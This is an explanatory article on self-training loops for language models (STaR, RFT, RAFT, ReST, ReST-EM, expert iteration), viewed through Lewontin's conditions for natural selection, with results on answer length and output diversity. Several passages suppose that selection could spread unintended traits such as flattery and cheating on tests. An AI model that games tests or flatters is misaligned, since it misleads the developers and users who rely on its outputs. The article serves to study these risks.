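# Training language models on their own filtered outputs, seen as selection with heredity

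## Background: the training loop and the conditions for natural selection

Developers often improve a language model by training it on a selection of its own outputs. The model writes many answers to a set of problems, a filter keeps the answers that meet some standard, and the developers train the model on those answers. They then repeat these steps with the new model. Each pass is called a round. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran such a loop at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics and programming problems, and got larger gains from the models' own filtered solutions than from solutions written by people. Their filter was a program that marked each solution right or wrong. A filter can also be a person, or a second model that grades or compares answers. Names for versions of the loop include expert iteration, self-taught reasoning and rejection-sampling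 fine-tuning.

The technique is in common use. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents in that paper repair software, and the basic method discards every attempt whose repair fails the tests. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of training for a model that handles images as well as text. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, three rounds produced 12,225 attempts, and the filter accepted 4,960 of them.

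Training a language model on its own filtered outputs seems to have the ingredients of natural selection, because the outputs vary, a filter keeps some of them, and later models resemble what it kept. Selection can change a population without anyone choosing the change. A trait, here, is any measurable feature of a model's outputs or behaviour, such as length, frequent use of a particular word, flattery, or cheating on tests. If outputs with some trait pass the filter more often, the trait may become more common even though the filter's designers never meant to reward it, in which case it is called an unintended trait.

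### Language models, sampling and fine-tuning

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation $y$. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and multiplies one probability per token:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. The model's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine these probabilities. Developers first set the weights by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict how books, articles, code and other documents continue. In an example from the AI company Anthropic, a document contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest well requires something like the ability to multiply.

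Sampling means drawing from this distribution. The computer picks a next token at random, in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text, and repeats until the text ends, so the same prompt gives different answers on different draws. A setting called temperature controls how different they are. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible token, and at temperature $\tau$ the token's probability is

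$$\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A high temperature evens the probabilities out, and a low one concentrates them on the likeliest token.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. An algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

averaged over the set, which amounts to raising the probability of those texts. Since probabilities add up to one, some other texts must lose. And because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the change spills over to prompts outside the set: a model fine-tuned on cheerful answers about cooking will probably be more cheerful about plumbing too. Without the spillover the loop would only teach a model to recite its old successes. With it, habits can travel as well as skills.

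### One round on one problem

Suppose a model samples eight solutions to 347 × 28, which is 9,716. Three reach the right answer. One splits 28 into 20 and 8 and adds 6,940 to 2,776, another multiplies 350 by 28 and subtracts 84, and the third starts from 347 × 30 = 10,410 and subtracts 694. The other five fail. Two lose a hundred in a carry and give 9,616, one subtracts 74 instead of 84, one subtracts 347 from 10,410 once instead of twice, and one stops before reaching an answer.

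The filter is a program that compares the final number with the known answer. It keeps three solutions and discards five, so the pass rate (the share of outputs of a given kind that the filter keeps) is three in eight. Real pass rates can be similar. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a weather-reporting project, a model with 4 billion parameters got full marks and used the required tool in 31.7% of its attempts, and one with 27 billion did so in 55.0%. The three kept solutions are added to those kept for thousands of other problems, and a fine-tuning step adjusts the weights to make all these texts more probable.

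The program scored only the last number, but fine-tuning raises the probability of the entire text, including its method, layout and tone. Suppose that two of the three kept solutions, and one of the five discarded ones, end with a rough check ("about 350 × 28, so a bit under 9,800"). The check is then in three of the eight samples but two of the three training texts. With so few samples, this shift could easily be luck. Change that comes from luck in sampling and training is called drift. If models get sums right more often when they check them, the same shift will appear across thousands of problems. Checking is then a correlated trait, which means that the filter does not score it but it is more common among the outputs the filter keeps.

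Both helpful and useless habits can spread this way. In *STaR*, an early version of the loop, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) explicitly state the underlying assumption that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. That is reasonable on average, but responses with correct answers can still contain unwanted habits. The Seed1.5-VL developers, for example, added hand-written rules to remove endless repetition and "overthinking" from responses that had already passed the correctness check.

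In the next round, the new model samples eight fresh solutions. The developers can then fine-tune the original model on the new data, as Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues do. This is a restarted loop, in which only data pass from round to round. In a continued loop, the developers train the previous round's model further, so the weights pass on too.

A round of training can fail to improve the model. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), two models each sampled eight responses per prompt and were trained on the first that passed the check. No version of the smaller model trained this way beat the starting point on the development data. The chosen version of the larger model did better than its starting point on the development data but worse on the final test, scoring 0.211 against 0.237.

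### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. The population will change as long as all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the argument.

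Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require genes. He pointed out that the correlation between parents and offspring could just as well come from culture, and concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve." One of his examples is a test tube in which an enzyme copies strands of RNA. Copying errors produce mutants, and the mutants that are copied faster take over. When the experimenters added a substance that slows copying, the ordinary strands took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both took 1.0 minute. The mutant's advantage depended on its environment, just as the pass rate of a trait in a model's outputs depends on the filter.

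The terms map onto training as follows.

| In biology | In the training loop | In the 347 × 28 example |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Sampling gives different outputs for the same prompt | Eight solutions by several methods |
| Differences in reproductive success | Some kinds of output have a higher pass rate | The filter keeps three and discards five |
| Heredity | A model trained on the kept outputs tends to reproduce their traits | The next samples use the kept methods more often |
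| Environment | The filter, together with the set of prompts | The answer-checking program |
| Generation | A round | Sample, filter, train |

Lewontin's 1970 version required fitness to be heritable. His 1978 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents alongside the first, required only that the differences between individuals be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. The later wording suits training better, because what matters about traits such as long answers or flattery is whether the new model has inherited them.

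A favoured trait may not spread even if the loop meets all the conditions. The encyclopedia describes populations that meet them but do not change, because selection keeps a mixture of types in balance. It also reports an objection from the philosopher Samir Okasha. A trait can be correlated with having many offspring, and offspring can resemble their parents on the whole, but the population can still stay the same if the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. Something similar could happen in training if a filter kept long answers mostly on essay questions, while the model learned length mostly from arithmetic, where few long answers pass.

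### What plays the organism

The table treats each output as the individual. This is convenient for counting, because the filter acts on outputs and the share of long ones is easy to measure. But unlike a typical organism, an output has no offspring of its own. It makes similar outputs more likely only through its effect on the weights, where its influence mixes with that of thousands of others.

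The other candidate for the unit of selection is the behaviour pattern behind the outputs, such as a tendency to write at length or to check a sum. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes this view, with the "cognitive pattern" as its unit, meaning a computation inside the AI that influences what the AI does. In its account, training selects a pattern when the behaviour it causes leads the pattern to gain influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a similar distinction in biology between replicators, which produce copies of themselves, and interactors, which interact as wholes with their environment and so determine which replicators get copied. An output looks most like an interactor and a behaviour pattern most like a replicator. On that reading, counting outputs is a way to measure how successfully the patterns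 are being copied.

Others treat the whole model, rather than a single output, as the organism. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) describes the model as the replicator and training as the counterpart of an organism's development. Hintze also requires self-replication. Engineers improve bus schedules by selection, but a schedule cannot copy itself, and neither can a sampled solution to 347 × 28. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) likewise applies selection to competing lineages of models. The choice of organism doesn't affect a count of how many kept answers are long, but it matters much more for claims that selection could give a model goals.

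### Do answers grow longer every round?

Suppose a grader slightly prefers long answers. A model writes 100 long and 100 short answers, and the grader keeps 55 of the long and 45 of the short, so the share of long answers rises from 50% in what the model wrote to 55% in what it trains on. If the new model reproduces that mixture exactly, the next round starts from 55% and the grader raises the share again. But the model may pick up only part of the shift, or overshoot it. Once nearly all answers are long by the old standard, they can keep getting longer only if sampling produces some that are longer than the model used to write and the grader still prefers them.

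A trait can grow, hold steady or fade over successive rounds of training, outcomes that Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) call amplification, maintenance and decay in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They plant a trait such as superstitious optimism in a model, train successive models on their predecessors' outputs, and have a judge model score the trait out of 100. A run counts as amplification if the score, in the fourth round or later, is at least 15 points above that of the model they first planted the trait in. With heredity alone, where models imitated earlier outputs without preferring some over others, traits mostly held steady or faded.

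Answers often get longer when a grader selects the training data. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model grade its own answers and trained it on pairs of a better and a worse one, which is similar to keeping the good answers and discarding the rest. Average answer length rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 over three successive models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, used a separate reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), and by the third round answers were about four times as long as the starting model's. Some of the added length may have made the answers better, but correcting for length lowered the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 57.6% to 45.5%. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for length, answers stayed close to GPT-4's in length and the corrected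 win rate rose to 50.5%.

Graders vary in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on padded answers and found a strong preference for the longer version in Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), almost none in GPT-4o (−0.04) and a mild preference for the shorter version in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on one benchmark, but warned against generalizing from this result. Some filters favor shorter answers by design. The filter in *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two correct attempts per question and breaks ties by choosing the shorter one.

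A filter that ignores the length of answers can still change it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one model whose answers grew longer when its training problems included hard mathematics and became drastically shorter when they did not. That model was trained with reinforcement learning, which updates the weights continually on scored samples rather than in separate rounds, but the selection pressure is of the same kind. If longer answers are right more often, answers get longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank almost to nothing with a standard reward for the final outcome. A reward that also graded the reasoning made them grow until training became unstable, and adding a length penalty to that reward kept their length within a narrow range.

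## How the main self-training methods work

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, a way to train game-playing programs that later inspired Zelikman and colleagues' STaR. The basic idea is to obtain outputs better than the model's usual ones, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. The methods for language models keep this idea but obtain the better outputs in other ways.

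### Expert iteration

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and the other the left and right edges. Anthony and colleagues trained a neural network, the apprentice, to assign a probability to each possible move in a position. It learned from the expert, a tree search program that simulates thousands of continuations before picking a move. The search is much slower than the network but plays better.

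A round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and counts how many of its simulations (usually 10,000) try each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict these counts.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search in the next round.

In step 3, the loss for a position $s$ is

$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

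where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the apprentice's probability for move $a$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that tried the move, and $n(s)$ is the total. This is the fine-tuning loss again, with a spread of moves as the target in place of a single text. A network trained on the spread was about 50 points stronger on the Elo rating scale than one trained only on the expert's chosen moves.

In step 4, the search adds a bonus to each move's score, proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)/(n(s,a)+1)$. The bonus steers early simulations toward moves to which the apprentice assigns high probability, and it shrinks as the search collects its own results for a move. Search with this bonus won 97% of its games against search without it.

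Later apprentices, which don't search, outplayed experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 iterations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, used the same method for Go.

The language-model methods below have no tree search, so the "expert" is the model plus a filter. This expert is weaker in one respect, because a filter can only choose among answers the model has already written. The Hex search tries every available move at least once, so it can find a strong move that the apprentice would almost never play. Anthony and colleagues point out that the gap between expert and apprentice limits how much the apprentice can learn in a round. With a filter, there is no gap if the model fails a problem every time, because there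 is nothing to keep, or if it always succeeds, because the kept answers are no better than the rest.

### Checking answers: STaR and RFT

STaR needs questions with known answers but only a handful of worked solutions. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, prompted with a few examples of written-out reasoning (ten for commonsense questions). The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the reasoning went into the training set if the answer was right. Each round retrained the original model on this set, and the rounds continued until performance leveled off. The model always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling at random, so each round produced only one ordinary attempt per question to filter.

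This basic loop eventually stalls, because questions the model gets wrong never enter the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. When the model fails a question, they put the correct answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. If the new reasoning ends in the right answer, they add it to the training set with the hint removed from the prompt, as if the model had produced the reasoning without it.

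Ordinary attempts draw reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, while rationalization draws it from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the known answer. Seeing the answer can lead the model to reasoning it would rarely write unaided, which no filter can do. However, in preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization led to many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning, and they left it out of their method.

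STaR's results were impressive for 2022:

| Test | GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly | STaR without rationalization | STaR with rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (five-way multiple choice) | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Rationalization helped much less on GSM8K. In a third experiment, on adding whole numbers, the model without rationalization became good at sums of one length only after mastering the next shorter length. Adding rationalization let it learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round. The loop works only if the model has some ability to begin with. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, failed to improve even on arithmetic.

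Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled far more solutions per question and ran only one round of what they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on GSM8K's human solutions, then used it to sample 100 solutions to each training question. They threw out every solution with a wrong answer or calculation, and kept one of the rest for each distinct list of equations. They then added these to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the whole set.

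Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 43.0% to 49.1% for one with 13 billion, but a model with 33 billion gained nothing (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The largest model wrote the most correct solutions, about 89 in every 100 compared with 53 for the smallest, but its solutions were more alike, with 2.8 distinct lists of equations per question compared with 5.3. When Yuan and colleagues trained the smallest model on solutions pooled from several models, its accuracy reached 49.3%. The variety of correct solutions seems to have mattered more than their number.

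Removing duplicates also changes what the loop selects for. If fifty correct solutions use one set of equations and a single solution uses another, each set contributes one training text. Rare methods therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the correct solutions, although the answer checker treats rare and common methods alike.

### Ranking by a reward model: RAFT and ReST

Many tasks, such as giving advice or translating, have no single correct answer to check against. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model as the filter. Each round takes a batch of prompts (2,048 in the main experiments), samples $K$ answers to each from the current model, and scores them. The top answer to each prompt goes into the training set. This continued loop runs until the reward stops rising.

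RAFT always keeps one in $K$ answers, however good or bad they are. Once a model gets everything right, an answer checker accepts every answer, but a ranking filter still keeps only one of 32 good answers. The reward model's small biases, for instance towards a certain tone, may then decide which one.

Sampling more answers per prompt makes selection stricter, but with diminishing returns. For rewards bounded by $B$, Dong and colleagues show that

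$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } K] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{one sample}] + \sqrt{\tfrac{B^2}{2}\log K}$$

Increasing $K$ from 8 answers to 32 quadruples the sampling but raises the last term by only 29%, which is a reason to run many rounds with a moderate $K$. The reported runs took roughly 10 to 18 rounds.

The RAFT paper tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. With 32 answers per prompt, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 2.08 from the same starting point. The average answer length rose from 145 to 156 under RAFT but fell to 128 under PPO, although both used the same reward model. The filter's criteria therefore do not fully determine what happens to a trait.

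Reinforced self-training (ReST) uses each set of samples for several rounds of training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied it to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. In the "Grow" step, the current model writes many translations of each sentence, and these join the original human translations. In the "Improve" step, a reward model scores the whole collection, and the translation model trains on everything above a threshold. The threshold then goes up, say from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same model trains further on each smaller set. After a few Improve steps, the newest model writes a fresh set of translations.

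Selection acts several times on the same outputs before any new variation appears. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much training data as one Grow step provides. The human translations stay in the training data throughout to keep the model from moving too far from them.

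### ReST-EM and its derivation

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 programs for each problem in APPS, a set of coding problems. They kept up to ten correct samples per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training set, and fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on them. Unlike ReST, ReST-EM adds no human solutions to the training set, and each round fine-tunes the original model rather than the one produced by the previous round.

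The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a general statistical method for fitting models when some quantities are hidden. Let $O = 1$ mean success, and let the probability of success for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ be proportional to its reward, $r(x,y)$. The goal is to make success likely, that is, to raise

$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(O=1 \mid x,y)$$

No computer can sum over every possible text, so the derivation introduces a second distribution over answers, $q(y \mid x)$. Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) then gives a lower bound:

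$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(O=1 \mid x,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the model's distribution and is zero when they are the same. The algorithm raises the bound by alternately adjusting $q$ and the model.

The E-step holds the model fixed at its current weights $\theta_t$ and finds the best $q$, which is

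$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\, p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} r(x,y')\, p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}$$

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is the model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Suppose the eight solutions to 347 × 28 each had probability 1/8. Then $q$ would give 1/3 to each of the three correct solutions and 0 to the other five. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers draws from $q$ without calculating it.

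The M-step holds $q$ fixed and moves the model toward it. Singh and colleagues write the resulting update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Wrong answers have a reward of zero and drop out, leaving only the log-probability of the right answers, which ordinary fine-tuning maximizes. This form leaves out the division in the formula for $q$, so problems with more correct solutions count for more. The cap of ten solutions per problem partly corrects for this.

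Neither step can lower the bound if each finds its true optimum. This guarantee covers only the training problems, and accuracy on new ones can still fall. On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so fresh samples from an improved model helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one.

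ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4 points respectively. Unlike the gains from RFT, these did not shrink for the larger model. Singh and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison with human solutions, training on one solution to each of about 5,000 problems. The model's own solutions still gave better results than the human ones.

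The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Outputs per prompt in a round | What selects them | Hints | Weights | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | One search per position | Tree search | No | Restarted | Several |
| STaR | One, plus one more after a failure | Answer check | Yes, after a failure | Restarted | Several |
| RFT | 100 | Answer and calculation checks, removal of duplicates | No | Trains the pre-trained model once | One |
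| RAFT | 8 to 32 | Highest reward | No | Continued | Several |
| ReST | Many | Reward above a rising threshold | No | Continued | One or two |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Answer check or test suite | No | Restarted | Up to three |

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original weights with continuing from the latest ones, using a PaLM 2 model. The two did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model did much better on a different set of programming problems.

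### How the loop relates to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of whatever the model currently writes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The slope of $J$ with respect to the weights is the policy gradient. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, it is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

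The gradient of the ReST-EM objective is nearly the same:

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_t}}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The only difference is the model that supplies the samples. If training begins from the model that wrote them, then $\theta = \theta_t$ and the two are equal. With a 0/1 reward, both add up the gradients of the correct answers. For 347 × 28, a policy-gradient step adds the gradients of the three correct solutions and divides by eight. Fine-tuning averages over only the kept texts, so it divides by three and takes a longer step in the same direction. Zelikman and colleagues note this connection for STaR, and Gulcehre and colleagues note it for the beginning of training in ReST.

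The match is exact only for that first step. Afterwards, reinforcement learning draws new samples from the changed model, while the fine-tuning run keeps using the old ones. In a loop that restarts training from the original model each round, even the first step matches only in round one, because in later rounds the samples come from the latest model.

The two also have different end points. On a single problem, any model that always answers correctly maximizes $J$, whichever correct answer it gives. Only $q$ maximizes $F$, so perfect imitation would remove the incorrect answers and keep the correct ones in their old proportions to one another.

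Another difference is that filtered fine-tuning has no negative examples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), samples a group of answers to each question and weights each by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

When three of eight solutions are correct, GRPO gives each correct one a weight of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, so it pushes the wrong solutions down directly. Fine-tuning makes them less likely only as a side effect of making the correct ones more likely. On a single problem with a great many fresh samples, subtracting the mean reward would only reduce the noise in a step, not change its direction. Real runs have few samples per problem and many steps, so the failures can provide useful information.

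GRPO also provides no training signal from a question if the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, since every weight is then zero. Filtered fine-tuning gets most of its texts from questions the model nearly always answers correctly, unless the number of texts per question is capped, as in ReST-EM.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured how much these differences matter by training a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems with GRPO and with RFT, using the same prompts and answer checker. On an even mix of easy, medium and hard problems, only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that RFT kept were for hard problems. Across three sets of prompts, GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on test problems than a single round of RFT, which hardly improved the model. Most of GRPO's improvement over the original model came on hard problems. On one set of prompts, three rounds of RFT closed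 about 30% of the gap. GRPO drew new samples 300 times in that comparison, so sampling more often might close more of the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of negative examples.

The 2023 papers found the opposite, with RAFT and ReST beating PPO. But the setup of those earlier comparisons somewhat favoured the new methods. Dong and colleagues, for example, trained the whole model under RAFT but only a small set of added weights under PPO, to save memory. Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 trial runs and used an existing GRPO recipe unchanged, which makes GRPO's advantage more convincing. The result still comes from one model and one kind of problem, and Chaudhry cites two studies from 2025 in which fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current model came close to GRPO.

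### Filtered fine-tuning in current training pipelines

Since 2025, several developers have used both methods in turn, using filtered fine-tuning to transfer what one model learned in reinforcement learning to another. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the best-known case. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples, trained it with GRPO, and then sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting model. It kept the correct ones, judging some with fixed rules and others with another model, DeepSeek-V3. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because the output was sometimes hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples.

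DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned the base model again, using no weights from the reinforcement-learning model. The new model still scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 74.0% for the model that had written the samples. The additional data may have helped, but a large part of the skill must have come through the kept samples. A second stage of reinforcement learning then produced the finished model. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with the 41,000 that the company lists for training DeepSeek-R1 itself.

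According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step, which adds successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, describes a design very close to DeepSeek's. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, the model from the first stage writes four candidate solutions per question. Those that meet the first stage's reward standard are used to train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model. The filter therefore selects again for whatever the reward favoured in the first stage, intended or not.

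Other pipelines keep outputs from more than one model. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, computers and websites. Its developers first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of four areas. A judge model then filtered the specialists' attempts, keeping about 90,000, and the developers fine-tuned a single general model on an equal mix from the four areas, so that model can inherit traits from all four specialists.

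*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose fine-tuning data came mostly from other companies' models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The developers replayed the correct attempts in the last phase of training. The outputs are still filtered, but the loop is open because the model that learns from the kept outputs does not write the next set. An unintended trait could still pass from one company's model to another's, but it could grow over successive rounds only if it got back into the models that supply the data.

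## Where variation among outputs comes from, and how it runs out

A filter can keep only what the model has written, so the variety in a round's samples limits what the filter can select, whether a better method or an unwanted habit.

### Sources of variation

Temperature is the most direct control. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Such a cutoff can rule out rare behaviours, because it gives zero probability to any text that needs a lower-ranked token, when every possible text would otherwise have some probability, however small. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that a base model (the model before this kind of training) gets worse above a temperature of 1.0, because its text becomes less coherent.

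Drawing more samples per prompt also helps, although many of the extra samples repeat earlier ones. Tree search in Hex and hints in STaR produce outputs the model would rarely reach unaided. Developers can also mix the model's reasoning with an expert's solution, as *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) does for problems the model cannot solve alone.

Altered prompts are another source of variation. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes training a model, before reinforcement learning, on solutions that follow a range of predefined problem-solving approaches. This helped only if the solutions were correct. Training on varied solutions with wrong answers left the model worse on all six benchmarks than skipping the step.

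### The chance of sampling a rare behaviour

Suppose each sample shows some behaviour with probability $p$. Then $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The table gives this chance for 8 samples, 32 samples, and the 240,000 samples in one round of ReST-EM on MATH (32 for each of 7,500 problems).

| Probability per sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 240,000 samples |
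|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.03% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000008% | 0.00003% | 0.24% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour takes about $3/p$ samples.

Tests can miss a rare unwanted trait that later appears among the samples generated for training. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 samples, developers who test a model on 1,000 have only a 1% chance of seeing it, but a training round of 240,000 will probably contain it. The round may produce only two or three examples, though, and they have to pass the filter. Any that do may teach the model very little among tens of thousands of other kept texts.

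The formula also assumes that $p$ is the same for every prompt. Cheating on tests might be very rare on average but common on a few problems that the model can't solve honestly. Those problems would then supply most of the examples.

### How filtering narrows the range of outputs

The same formula gives the standard measure of how much a model can do with repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does, averaged over problems. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

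$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If three of eight solutions to 347 × 28 are correct, pass@1 is 37.5% and pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 64%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. For example, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training, then 90% and 0.1% after. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%, because the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

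Perfect imitation would keep correct solutions in their old proportions, but real rounds use a limited number of samples. A correct method with a 1% chance per sample is missing from 32 samples 72% of the time. Training then raises the probability of other methods and lowers that of the missing one, so it is even less likely to appear in the next round. (Loops without a filter can also lose rare outputs, a problem known as model collapse.) Once all the samples for a problem are alike, filtering can no longer favor one method over another.

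Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, measured variation among outputs over nine rounds of a continued loop. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH, sampling 32 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1.0. One version kept every solution with the right answer. Another also used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. With the answer check alone, the share of distinct sets of equations among correct solutions fell sharply. The process reward model largely prevented this, perhaps because an answer check lets through many similar solutions of mixed quality.

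| Training on MATH | pass@1 | pass@32 | Problems with at least four different correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Self-training, answer check | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Self-training, answer check and process reward model | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

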